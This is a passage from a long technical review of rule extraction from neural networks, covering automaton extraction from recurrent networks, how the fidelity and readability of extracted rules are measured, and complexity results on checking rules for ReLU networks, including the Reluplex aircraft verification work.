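The choice of problems also favoured automata. Jacobsson suggests that researchers may have been biased towards looking for automata in networks because they had so often used automata to generate the training strings. These tasks had short, exact rules from the start, whereas Smolensky's thesis was about skills such as understanding language, for which nobody had such rules.

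### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued that an extracted automaton may be a product of how the researcher divides up the hidden states. He relied on the standard definition from automata theory, that a system is in the same state on two occasions only if it would give the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby activations grouped into one cell may not meet this condition. In the invented network, 0.999 and 0.54 are both in the upper half of the range, but from 0.54 the network will forget the 0 after one more 1, while from 0.999 it will take eight.

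Twenty intervals are enough to fix the problem in that example, but Kolen argued that for some networks no finite number of intervals is enough, because tiny differences between activations keep growing. He demonstrated this with a network that has three recurrent units and outputs A or B. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network can reach.

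A simpler system that behaves in the same way starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops any whole part. After each step, it outputs A if the result is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give the same first six outputs, but the seventh is A for 0.300 and B for 0.301. The gap between the numbers doubles at each step, so if the cells were a thousand times smaller, two numbers starting in the same cell would give the same outputs for only about ten more steps.

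The method of Giles and colleagues would not reveal this problem, because it follows only the first point that reaches each cell and so always produces an automaton with a single next state for each symbol. With two cells, it would wrongly represent the doubling system as alternating between A and B if it started from 0.3, and as giving A forever if it started from 0.2.

Kolen also argued that the complexity of the machine a researcher finds comes from the observer. In Kolen's example, a dot moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer writes "l" or "r" at regular intervals to record whether it is on the left or the right. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, whose lengths never differ by more than one. If the observer collects such runs from dots moving at many different speeds, they form a language in which the number of l's must approximately match the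 number of r's, however large the numbers are. No finite automaton can count without limit, so recognising this language takes a context-free grammar, which is more powerful. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, three numbers have to match, and even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the dots are the same.

This argument depends on collecting runs from dots with different speeds. According to Kolen, one dot with a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs when the circle has two regions, and a finite automaton can recognise three fixed patterns. A trained network, with its one set of weights, is more like a single dot than a collection of them. The argument still gives good reason not to conclude from an extracted grammar that a network has a certain kind of computing power.

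### Answers to Kolen

Jacobsson considered Kolen's criticism justified but thought extraction was still worth pursuing. He mentioned a possible flaw in Kolen's argument that Peter Tiňo had pointed out. The observer of the dot also divides up time, by looking only at intervals, but a researcher does not have to because most recurrent networks already run in separate steps.

A stronger answer is that many trained networks are not chaotic. Their hidden states can have attractors, small regions towards which nearby states move. Inside such a region, differences between activations shrink, so all the points in a suitable cell have the same future. If the invented network had a self-connection weight of 10 instead of 5 and a bias of −5 instead of −2.9, a high activation would settle near 0.993, and the network would retain the 0 however many 1s followed.

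Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks went through two main stages as they learned, and that with long enough training they can become true finite automata because of their attractors. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also obtained networks that correctly recognised strings of any length. Casey proved in 1996 that extraction can work whenever a network robustly behaves like a finite automaton, meaning that small disturbances do not change its answers. The automaton's states then correspond to real regions of the network's activity, so the automaton describes how the network computes as well as what it outputs. These networks are the best counterexamples to a strong version of Smolensky's thesis, though only for tasks with a few discrete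 states.

Casey's result doesn't establish whether a given network is of this kind. Blair and Pollack proposed testing this by making the cells smaller and seeing whether the number of states keeps growing. If the number levels off, the network probably behaves like a finite automaton, and if it keeps growing, any finite automaton is at best an approximation. The test has to stop at some resolution, so it can't rule out a difference that appears only with smaller cells.

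Das and Mozer changed the network instead. They designed their system, DOLCE, on the assumption that the task requires a limited number of states and that the network's activations are noisy versions of them. DOLCE clusters the activations during training, which encourages separate states to form. Like MofN's dependence on expert rules, this makes extraction easier by restricting the networks to which the method applies.

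Every network on a digital computer is also a finite automaton. Three hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers have at most 2⁹⁶ combinations of activations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. This technically answers Kolen, but an automaton of that size would be useless. As with feedforward networks, an exact description always exists, and the disagreement is about whether there is a short one.

Jacobsson's method, CrySSMEx, allows approximate descriptions of a network. It produces a series of increasingly detailed automata in which one state can lead to several others with different probabilities. If the network is chaotic, the model's transitions are uncertain, so the user can see that the model does not fully predict the network.

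Kolen did not object to extraction as a way of designing an automaton. If an engineer trains a network, extracts an automaton and throws the network away, it doesn't matter whether the automaton described the network correctly.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Kolen also asked why anyone would train a network to learn a regular language when Angluin had published an efficient algorithm for learning such languages in 1987. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used that algorithm to study trained networks.

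Angluin's algorithm learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first is the membership query, which Trepan also used and which here concerns whether a particular string belongs to the language. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. A trained network can answer membership queries by classifying the string, but nobody can check a network on every possible string, so the second kind of question needs a substitute.

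Weiss and colleagues built a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into cells, as Giles and colleagues had done. They compared it with the automaton that Angluin's algorithm proposed, and when they found a string on which the two disagreed, they ran the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave the string to Angluin's algorithm as a counterexample. If the division of the hidden states was at fault, the program split the cell responsible. The method therefore makes cells smaller only where there is evidence that they are too big, and does not have to divide every unit's range equally.

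Weiss and colleagues' method also searches for a network's mistakes, whereas the older method could stop as soon as its automaton fitted the training strings. They found misclassified strings in networks that had made no errors on their test data. This kind of extraction can help people who are worried about hidden faults, as the pneumonia team was.

The method can still miss faults, because the two automata may agree and both be wrong about the network. For the invented network, Angluin's algorithm would probably propose the correct two-state automaton after testing the network on a few short strings. If the hidden states were divided only into high and low, the second automaton would be the same, so the program would find no disagreement and never try a 0 followed by eight 1s. A finer division at the start makes such a miss less likely but takes more time.

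In 2019 the same three researchers extended the approach by extracting automata with probabilities from networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. In 2021 Daniel Yellin and Weiss went beyond regular languages to some context-free ones, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Angluin's algorithm, when applied to a network trained on brackets, produces a series of automata that handle deeper and deeper nesting. Yellin and Weiss looked for the pattern that each automaton adds to the one before and turned it into a grammar.

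The grammar covers brackets nested to any depth, but a network with a fixed number of units and limited precision can keep count only up to some depth. Smolensky had described the circuit network in similar terms. The grammar describes what the network would do under ideal conditions, and finding the depth at which the network starts making mistakes still requires testing it.

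## Whether extracted rules were both faithful and readable

Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging the quality of extracted rules in their 1995 survey. Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility were three of them. The fourth, consistency, concerns what happens when somebody trains the network again. According to Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, this was still the prevailing framework nine years later, and researchers usually measured the criteria as follows:

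| Criterion | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test cases that the rules classify correctly |
| Fidelity | Share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer |
| Consistency | Whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way |
| Comprehensibility | Number of rules and number of conditions in each |

Consistency can conflict with fidelity. Two networks trained from different starting weights may each be right about 90% of new cases and still disagree on up to 20% of them. Rules that match each network perfectly must then disagree just as often, while a method that always produced the rule "every patient is healthy" would be perfectly consistent. The measure also compares only the rules' answers, not their wording. If two symptoms nearly always occur together, one set of rules may mention the first symptom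 and the next set the second, yet the two sets would count as consistent. A lender whose stated reasons changed in this way whenever it retrained its network might have to justify the change. Craven did not include consistency in his list of requirements.

### Which of the network's errors a tree repeats

A fidelity score counts all disagreements equally, but a person looking for a network's faults cares most about the cases the network gets wrong, and whether the extracted description gets them wrong too. Craven and Shavlik did not report how often Trepan's trees did so, but for problems with two classes it can be calculated from the averages they published.

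If there are only two possible answers and the tree disagrees with the network, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding the network's error rate to the tree's therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice, which gives

share of cases both get wrong = (network error + tree error − disagreement) / 2

On heart disease, the network and the tree both misclassified (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9% of patients. The network misclassified 15.5% in total, so the tree repeated about 90% of its errors. The error and disagreement rates in the table below come from Craven and Shavlik's results, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

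| Problem | Network error | Tree error | Disagreement | Both wrong | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 13.90% | 90% |
| Voting | 7.8% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 6.45% | 83% |
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 8.6% | 7.6% | 3.45% | 58% |
| Promoters | 9.4% | 12.4% | 14.3% | 3.75% | 40% |

The trees had a fidelity of 85.7% on promoters, but they repeated only about 18 of the roughly 44 errors the network made on the 468 sequences. They also made about 40 errors that the network did not. A biologist who used the trees to look for the network's mistakes would therefore have missed more than half of them, and most of the mistakes she found would have been made only by the trees.

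A biologist who had never seen the network but labeled every test sequence correctly would agree with it whenever it was right. Her fidelity would therefore equal the network's accuracy, which was 90.6% on promoters, higher than Trepan's fidelity, and 94.1% on protein coding, where Trepan's fidelity was 92.4%. The fidelity scores on these two problems are thus weak evidence that the trees describe the network rather than the DNA. The evidence is better on heart disease and voting, where Trepan's fidelity was well above the network's accuracy.

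This problem gets worse as networks improve. If a network is wrong in 2% of cases, rules with 98% fidelity might repeat none of its errors. Fidelity alone guarantees that the rules repeat some of the errors only when they disagree with the network less often than the network is wrong.

Craven ran Trepan again for his thesis with more made-up cases and a higher size limit. On promoters, fidelity rose to 89.1%, and by the same formula the share of the network's errors that the trees repeated rose to 59%. But the trees grew from about 24 conditions on average to more than 105. On protein coding, fidelity rose from 92.4% to 94.1%, while the share of repeated errors stayed at 58%. The trees' accuracy also rose by 1.7 percentage points, so on balance all the extra agreement was on sequences that the network classified correctly.

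Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by reporting fidelity separately for the cases the network gets right and those it gets wrong, which requires no extra experiments. Towell and Shavlik had done something similar when they reported that MofN's rules repeated few of their networks' errors.

A tree can repeat a large share of a network's errors without capturing anything specific to that network, because some heart patients look healthy on every measurement and almost any sensible model will misclassify them. The calculation also counts only predictions that disagree with the recorded answers. It would not have counted the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data as an error, because the asthmatics in the records did die less often.

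### A tree with two tests

Researchers who measured readability by size usually counted rules, tests or conditions. These counts can differ a great deal, as one of the protein-coding trees in Craven's thesis shows. In the parts of DNA that code for proteins, a cell reads the sequence in three-letter words called codons. The network had 64 inputs, one for the presence or absence of each possible codon. The tree works like this:

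1. If fewer than 11 of 13 listed conditions hold, the sequence is noncoding.
2. Otherwise, count how many of another 28 conditions hold. If at least 14 do, the sequence is noncoding, and if fewer do, it is coding.

With only two tests, the tree looks far simpler than C4.5's trees for the same problem, which had about 153 tests on average. Craven also counted conditions, which makes the gap much smaller, at 41 against 153. (The tree is simpler than most. Trepan's protein-coding trees in the thesis averaged nine tests and about 70 conditions.)

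The gap disappears if one writes the tests as conjunctive rules. A test that requires 11 of 13 conditions becomes 78 rules, and one that requires 14 of 28 becomes 40,116,600. None of those 40 million rules can be shortened, because 13 conditions are not enough to pass the test.

Nobody would write the test out like that, so it would be unfair to call the tree unreadable for that reason. A biologist can apply the tree with a pencil by ticking off the conditions that hold, but this is slow. To classify a sequence as coding, she has to find at least 11 conditions that hold in the first list and at least 15 that fail in the second, which takes at least 26 checks. A tree with 153 single-condition tests would need only seven or eight checks per sequence if it were balanced. C4.5's trees were probably less balanced, but the bigger tree could easily take less work to classify one sequence.

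Understanding the tree as a whole is a different task, and 153 branching tests surely make it harder than two lists do. Yet the second list's meaning is hard to state. Half of its conditions require a codon to be present and half require one to be absent, all count equally, and none is decisive. Craven quotes Ryszard Michalski's 1983 principle that each component of a learned description should make sense as a single chunk that people can put directly into ordinary language. A requirement that at least 14 of 28 such conditions hold hardly meets that standard.

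The first list is more informative. It includes the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, the three codons at which a cell stops building a protein. They should not appear in the middle of a coding region, so a biologist would welcome these conditions. But the test lets any two of its 13 conditions fail, so a sequence with two different stop codons could still pass, and the tree might classify it as coding.

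That kind of discovery makes readable descriptions worth having. But she can't tell from the tree alone whether the network makes the same mistake. She would have to run the network on sequences that contain stop codons.

Craven called comprehensibility problematic to measure, and claimed only that simpler descriptions are better within a given representation language, other things being equal. Comparing the size of Trepan's trees with C4.5's goes somewhat beyond that claim, because only Trepan's language includes m-of-n tests. Counting an m-of-n test as n conditions is a reasonable correction, but it assumes a 14-of-28 test is as easy to read as 28 separate tests. It might be easier, because it is only a list, or harder, because the reader has to keep all 28 conditions in mind to see what the test does.

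### Extraction for the user or for the network

Zhou thought researchers were asking too much when they pursued high accuracy and high fidelity at once. When the network is wrong about a new case, rules that copy its answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. He called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. His own group had run into it with a method that could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings. They had not said which settings people should prefer.

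Zhou answered that it depends on the goal. Somebody who wants an accurate, readable model is extracting rules *using* a neural network, merely as a tool. Zhou would then drop fidelity as a criterion, since it doesn't matter whether the rules reproduce the network's mistakes. Somebody who wants to understand a trained network is extracting rules *for* it. Zhou would then drop accuracy, and he pointed out that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable, because they can't be showing how it works.

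Distinguishing the accuracy of rules from their fidelity to the network clears up much of the confusion in the earlier experiments. MofN's rules left out most of the networks' errors, which made them useful for correcting the biologists' rules about DNA but poorly suited to inspecting the networks. A lender that discards the network after extraction needs the rules only to be accurate. If it keeps the network to make decisions, the rules it uses for its notices have to match the network, including its mistakes.

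Zhou considered readable, accurate models the main goal and understanding the network a secondary one. Many of the critics cared more about understanding the network, at least if it was going to stay in use. A better set of rules is little help to an engineer certifying a network for an aircraft if the aircraft will run the network and not the rules.

The dilemma also explains only a minority of the disagreements between Trepan's trees and the networks, because it arises only when the network is wrong. By the arithmetic above, the network was right and the tree was wrong in 60% to 73% of the disagreements, depending on the problem. Copying the network in those cases would have improved both fidelity and accuracy. Even perfect fidelity would have made the trees more accurate on all four problems, because the networks were more accurate than the trees.

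Zhou's advice to ignore accuracy when studying a network also goes a little too far. Accuracy is a bad target for this kind of extraction, but it is still worth measuring because the shared-error calculation needs the accuracy of both the network and the rules. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether the rules match the network where it is right, where it is wrong, or both.

### Tests with readers

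Researchers in the 1990s mostly judged whether people could understand extracted rules by measuring the rules' size. Craven cited psychological studies as evidence that people prefer simple concepts. Towell and Shavlik relied on their own reading of their rules. Neither they nor Setiono or Thrun seem to have tested whether doctors or biologists understood the rules.

Some researchers at the time studied how people read rules that programs had learned directly from data. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Beyond Concise and Colorful*, showed that people found learned categories easier to understand when the categories were consistent with what they already knew. Two extracted rules of the same length can therefore differ in readability.

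It also creates a problem for anyone who measures readability by asking people to judge rules. Craven's printed tree for heart disease begins with ten conditions and classifies a patient as healthy if at least four hold. One of the ten is a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl. High blood sugar is a sign of diabetes, which makes heart disease more likely, so a doctor would probably expect it to count toward heart disease. That condition is the one she most needs to notice, but it might lead her to rate the tree as less comprehensible.

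Controlled comparisons of formats came later. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked inexperienced users to solve problems using decision tables, trees, ordinary rules, and rules with conditions on weighted sums. The participants answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and also preferred them. This supports the earlier decision by Baesens and colleagues to turn their credit rules into tables. Baesens also worked on the 2011 study, though, so an independent replication would be useful.

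*User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability* (Allahyari and Lavesson, 2011) found that people considered trees easier to understand than rules. Simpler models were easier to understand on only one of the study's two datasets. Studies like this led Piltaver and colleagues to argue in *Comprehensibility of classification trees* that measures based only on complexity are too simple, and that comprehensibility is ill-defined and subjective.

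In a larger study, *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves, the depth and the branching of trees, and had 69 people answer 98 questions about them. The most important factor was how far down the tree a person had to go to answer a question, which researchers had usually overlooked. The total size of a tree is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to use on one patient, since most of the tree is irrelevant to that patient. A large tree with short paths is easier to use than its size suggests. The protein-coding tree would still be hard to use, because the tests along its three short paths are very long.

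Intermediate concepts can also make rules harder to use. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that adding new intermediate concepts considerably slowed people using the rules, while repeating the same condition in several rules had much less effect. Methods that extract rules one unit at a time produce many such concepts, and in an ordinary network these have no names.

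Even a few weights may be hard to use. Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, found that skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the behaviour of small logistic regression models from their weights. Logistic regression was one of the kinds of model that the pneumonia team had chosen because people could read it. A reader can easily see that asthma has a negative weight, but it is harder to work out what the model will predict for a particular patient.

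*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the result most at odds with the case for readability. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's workings and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a model with few features and visible workings were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

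The participants were not experts looking for faults, and a doctor who spent an afternoon going through a list of rules might do much better. Still, following a model and catching its mistakes are evidently different skills, and counting conditions measures neither. The participants in these studies also never saw m-of-n tests, the form that made Trepan's trees so compact, and never had to judge a network from rules that matched it only most of the time.

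## Whether exact rules can be computed for large networks

Exact rules give the network's answer for every possible input, so readers would not have to guess where an explanation fails. Such rules always exist if the network has finitely many possible inputs. Computing them requires finding candidate rules, checking them against the network, and writing down the ones that pass. For the same network, one of these steps can be trivial and another infeasible.

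### How many rules there are to try

With n yes-or-no inputs there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctive rules, or 2ⁿ if, as in a single unit, one knows which way each input pushes the answer. Limiting the number of conditions reduces the count further. These are the figures for 20 inputs:

| Most conditions allowed | Candidate rules | Candidates if every input's direction is known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,921 | 1,351 |
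| 6 | 3,064,209 | 60,460 |
| 10 | 320,420,753 | 616,666 |
| No limit | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 |

A computer that tested a billion rules per second could test the largest number of rules in the table in under four seconds. With 40 inputs it would need about 385 years, or 18 minutes if the direction of each input's effect were already known. Limiting rules to at most three conditions keeps the search manageable even for 100 inputs, which allow about 1.3 million such rules. But as Craven pointed out, the number of rules grows exponentially with the limit, so the limit doesn't help with a network whose valid rules all have ten or more conditions.

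Trying a unit's largest weights first reduces the number of rules the search examines, but each extra input still nearly doubles that number. Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that, for n inputs, it grows roughly as 2ⁿ × √(2/πn). For 20 inputs, the expression gives about 187,000, or 18% of the roughly one million candidates.

### When the exact answer is too long

Suppose a unit has 21 inputs with equal weights and outputs "yes" when at least 11 of them are on. A valid conjunctive rule for "yes" needs 11 conditions, because with only ten, all the other inputs could be off and the unit would output "no". Every choice of 11 inputs gives a valid rule, and none is redundant, because when exactly those 11 inputs are on, no other rule applies. The exact description therefore has 352,716 rules, the most that any single unit with 21 yes-or-no inputs can need. Reading one rule every ten seconds,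 eight hours a day, would take about four months.

One m-of-n rule, "11 of 21", replaces them all. A decision tree with one condition per test is even larger than the set of conjunctive rules. It needs 705,432 leaves because it can track the count only by branching. If branches that had reached the same count could rejoin, 121 tests would be enough.

The list of conjunctive rules for this unit is long because such rules can't express counting directly, so a faster computer would not have shortened it. Adding m-of-n rules shortens the list only for networks that count inputs of roughly equal importance.

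Even when a short list of rules exists, finding it can be hard. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a simplified proof that deciding whether k conjunctive rules can reproduce a complete table of right answers is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. The table itself doubles in length with each extra input, so for a large network even writing it out is prohibitive.

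Rules can in principle describe a network's class labels exactly, but they usually can't do the same for its numerical score. Adrian Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* deals with networks of ReLU units, a type now in common use, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Wurm shows that a finite set of rules of the usual kinds, including m-of-n rules, can completely determine such a network's output only if the output never changes. For example, if a network's output simply equals its input, between 0 and 1, the rule "if the input is between 0.3 and 0.4, so is the output" is true of it. But the rule is also true of other networks, and narrowing the ranges reduces the possible difference between their outputs without eliminating it. Ending each rule with an equation, as ANFIS does, would solve this problem, because a ReLU network's output follows a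 linear equation within each region of its inputs. However, a large network may have an enormous number of regions.

### Why one rule can be hard to check

Checking a rule for a single unit takes a few additions. Checking one for a network with hidden layers can take far longer, even if the rule is very short. Wurm proved that checking rules for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete.

One input that meets a rule's conditions but gets a different answer is enough to prove the rule false. If the rule is true, nobody knows of a similarly short proof that would work for every network. Problems in which a "no" always has a short, easily checked proof form the class co-NP, and the hardest of them are called co-NP-complete. A fast method for any co-NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's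 size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Wurm's proof starts from the satisfiability problem. This gives a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Wurm turns the list into a network:

1. Each letter becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
2. Two values represent the letter and its negation: 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, with anything below 0 raised to 0. At most one of them can be positive.
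3. For each clause, the network adds the three values the clause mentions and cuts the sum off at 1.
4. The output is the sum of the clause values, minus one less than the number of clauses, or 0 if that is negative.

The output can reach 1 only if every clause equals 1. For example, the clauses might be "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c". If a is 1 and the others are 0, both clauses equal 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the second clause equals 0, so the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

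The rule is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". It is false in this example because the first setting is a counterexample. In general, the rule is true exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. A program that could check every such rule quickly could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

The same construction shows why finding the shortest exact set of rules for a network is hard. A network that never outputs "yes" needs no rules for "yes", and deciding whether it ever does is the satisfiability problem again. Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996) addressed the theory of extraction when most work in the field was still experimental. Two years later, Tickle and colleagues, including Golea, still called for a consistent theoretical basis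 for what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

### Proofs about aircraft networks

Gallant's interval test and validity interval analysis were both earlier attempts to verify extracted rules, although Wurm wrote that he knew of none. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions while its output meets another. A rule holds if no input meets its conditions while the output violates its conclusion, so Wurm's complexity result is nearly the same as the earlier one, stated in the opposite direction. Wurm, who does not cite *Reluplex*, covers more kinds of rules. He also shows that it is hard to check whether a set of rules contradicts itself or leaves some input undecided.

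Katz and colleagues also built a checker, Reluplex, which worked better than the theory might suggest. Once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can look for a counterexample. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It temporarily allows units to have inconsistent inputs and outputs, repairs them one at a time, and tries fixing a unit as on or off only when the repairs keep failing.

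The researchers tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. The networks were meant to replace a table of manoeuvres that took up more than 2 GB of memory, a problem for certified aircraft hardware.

Two of the properties were that a network would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they applied, one in about eight hours and the other in about three and a half. It proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks in about 110 hours, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. In the reported results, the guesses about units were nested at most 69 deep, far short of 300.

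Although checking is hard in the worst case, it was possible in practice for these networks, which had many more hidden units than most of those in the extraction experiments of the 1990s. But the networks had only five inputs, and Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof. People also wrote the properties to be checked, whereas an extraction method would have had to find them.

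With a reliable checker, some rules would be easy to find. A program could start from a single case, such as a patient with 30 yes-or-no findings, and drop each condition that the rule didn't need, as in Thrun's search for the robot arm. After 30 checks, every remaining condition would be necessary, but a different, shorter rule might also cover the patient. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the shortest rule is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, even for a network with one hidden layer. A lender would face this problem if it wanted to give a rejected applicant the smallest set of facts that was enough to determine the refusal.

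### Guarantees without completeness

An extraction method is sound if every rule it produces is true of the network, and complete if its rules also cover everything the network does. A method that only needs to be sound can avoid part of the difficulty. In 2001, Artur d'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay published a method that they proved to be sound.

Their method orders the possible combinations of inputs. In some networks, which they called regular, each input pushes the output in only one direction. If such a network outputs "yes" when only x1 and x2 are on, switching on other inputs that push towards "yes" can't change the output. One run of the network therefore settles many cases. They proved that the method is both sound and complete for regular networks. Other networks have hidden units that push in conflicting directions, so the method extracts rules from regular parts of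 the network and combines them in a way that keeps the result sound.

Even in a regular network, the ordering doesn't always save much work. Suppose a unit answers "yes" when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are on. A program that could only observe answers would have to try all 705,432 cases with exactly 10 or exactly 11 inputs on, because the network could give the opposite answer in any one of them without contradicting its other answers. A program that could read the weights could detect immediately that they were all equal.

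### Estimating fidelity from random cases

Somebody who can accept occasional mismatches can avoid most of these costs by comparing the rules with the network on random cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the fidelity in a sample of N independent cases differs from the true fidelity by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To be 95% confident of an estimate within one percentage point, one sets ε to 0.01 and the probability to 0.05, which gives

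N = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445

The formula does not include the number of inputs, hidden units or weights, so a network with a billion weights needs no more cases than one with 300, though it takes longer to run.

The calculation assumes that somebody chose the rules before drawing the sample. Choosing among many candidates takes more cases, though not many more. With 20 inputs, about 128,000 cases are enough to estimate how often the network contradicts each of the 3.5 billion conjunctive rules, to within one percentage point for all of them at once, again with 95% confidence. The program would still have to search through the 3.5 billion rules for a good one, which is one reason Trepan builds its tree one test at a time and doesn't promise the best possible tree.

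An overall estimate of fidelity is a poor guide to how well the rules match the network on rare inputs. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain condition, and the rules disagree with the network about every such patient. This lowers the fidelity by only 0.01 percentage points. A sample of 18,445 patients would contain about two of these patients on average, and would have a 16% chance of containing none. To estimate the fidelity for these patients to within one percentage point, a researcher would need 18,445 of them, which would mean sampling about 184 million patients in all.

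The researcher could instead generate patients with that condition, but would have to think of the condition first, and these patients could be as unrealistic as some of the cases Trepan makes up.

Katz and colleagues made a similar objection to earlier tests of the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the encounters were chosen at random and none went wrong, one could be 95% confident that the system would fail in fewer than about one in 500,000. But the inputs are continuous, so there are always untested points between the tested ones, and a proof covers those too.

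### Whether hardness explains the failures

Worst-case results show that no fast method can extract exact rules from every network, if these problems are as hard as is usually believed. They do not show that trained networks are among the hard cases. A network trained to recognise heart disease may be much easier to analyse than one built from a satisfiability problem, which is designed to be difficult.

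Some of the extraction problems of the 1990s were also too small for computational hardness to matter. A network with 15 yes-or-no inputs has 32,768 possible cases, and a computer of the time could have tried them all. The result would have been exact but too long for anyone to want to read. A network that reads 57 DNA bases has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible input sequences, which is too many to try, so the computing time needed for searching and checking did matter.

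The size of the output was often the more immediate problem. Thrun's program could prove its rules about the robot arm, but 10,000 rules still did not cover every case. Craven observed that conjunctive descriptions of networks were often very large and incomprehensible, and that most methods gave users no controlled way to trade fidelity for a shorter description. He also noticed that the most general methods, such as validity interval analysis, tended to scale worst, while faster ones, such as Alexander and Mozer's templates, worked on fewer kinds of network.

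The same question has come up in research on circuits, which are small sets of units that produce some behaviour of a larger network. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer when it runs on its own. For one given input, the problem is NP-complete, and running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it. The problem is harder for all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every counterexample. The difficulty remains for networks with few layers and under the standard ways of accepting an approximate answer.

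An easier version of the problem is to find a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one unit it can't do without. A program can remove units one at a time until the answer changes, and then put the last one back. This takes at most one run per unit, but the circuit may contain many other units it doesn't need, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits. They think this helps explain why researchers often find circuits that are larger than necessary or that stop matching the network outside the test cases.

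They think the available evidence is against the idea that trained networks have a structure that makes the general problem easy. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, because an unfaithful circuit might mean that the search was too hard, but it might also mean that the network has no small circuit for that behaviour, or that switching units off was a poor way to test which ones mattered. The results from Reluplex are more encouraging, though they concern checking a given rule, which is the easier task. Work on combining the two continues, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

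## Why rule extraction lost ground after the 1990s

Two of the field's leading researchers, Craven and Shavlik (1999), wrote in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have after nearly a decade of active research. They thought it was more important than ever and could still have a large impact if researchers worked on several commonly overlooked issues.

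The methods themselves had improved a lot by then. Trepan could describe an ordinary network with a tree of about a dozen tests that kept part of the network's advantage over other tree learners, and Thrun's program could prove rules about small networks. Extraction also required less computation than before. Kurfess's *Neural Networks and Structured Knowledge* introduced a journal issue from 2000 that included FERNN, a method by Setiono and Leow. FERNN finds the hidden units that matter most and removes their irrelevant connections without the retraining that earlier methods needed. Its trees were about as accurate and as small as the ones those methods produced.

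Craven and Shavlik were disappointed while the field was still active. The number of papers fell later, and the decline may have had different causes from the methods' limited use.

### How much the research declined

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, searched the literature for papers that presented a new method and tested it. They found 89, the first from 1988. Many appeared in the 1990s, after which the number declined until a recent revival. The average was two or three new methods a year, so the field was small even allowing for papers that did not meet their standards.

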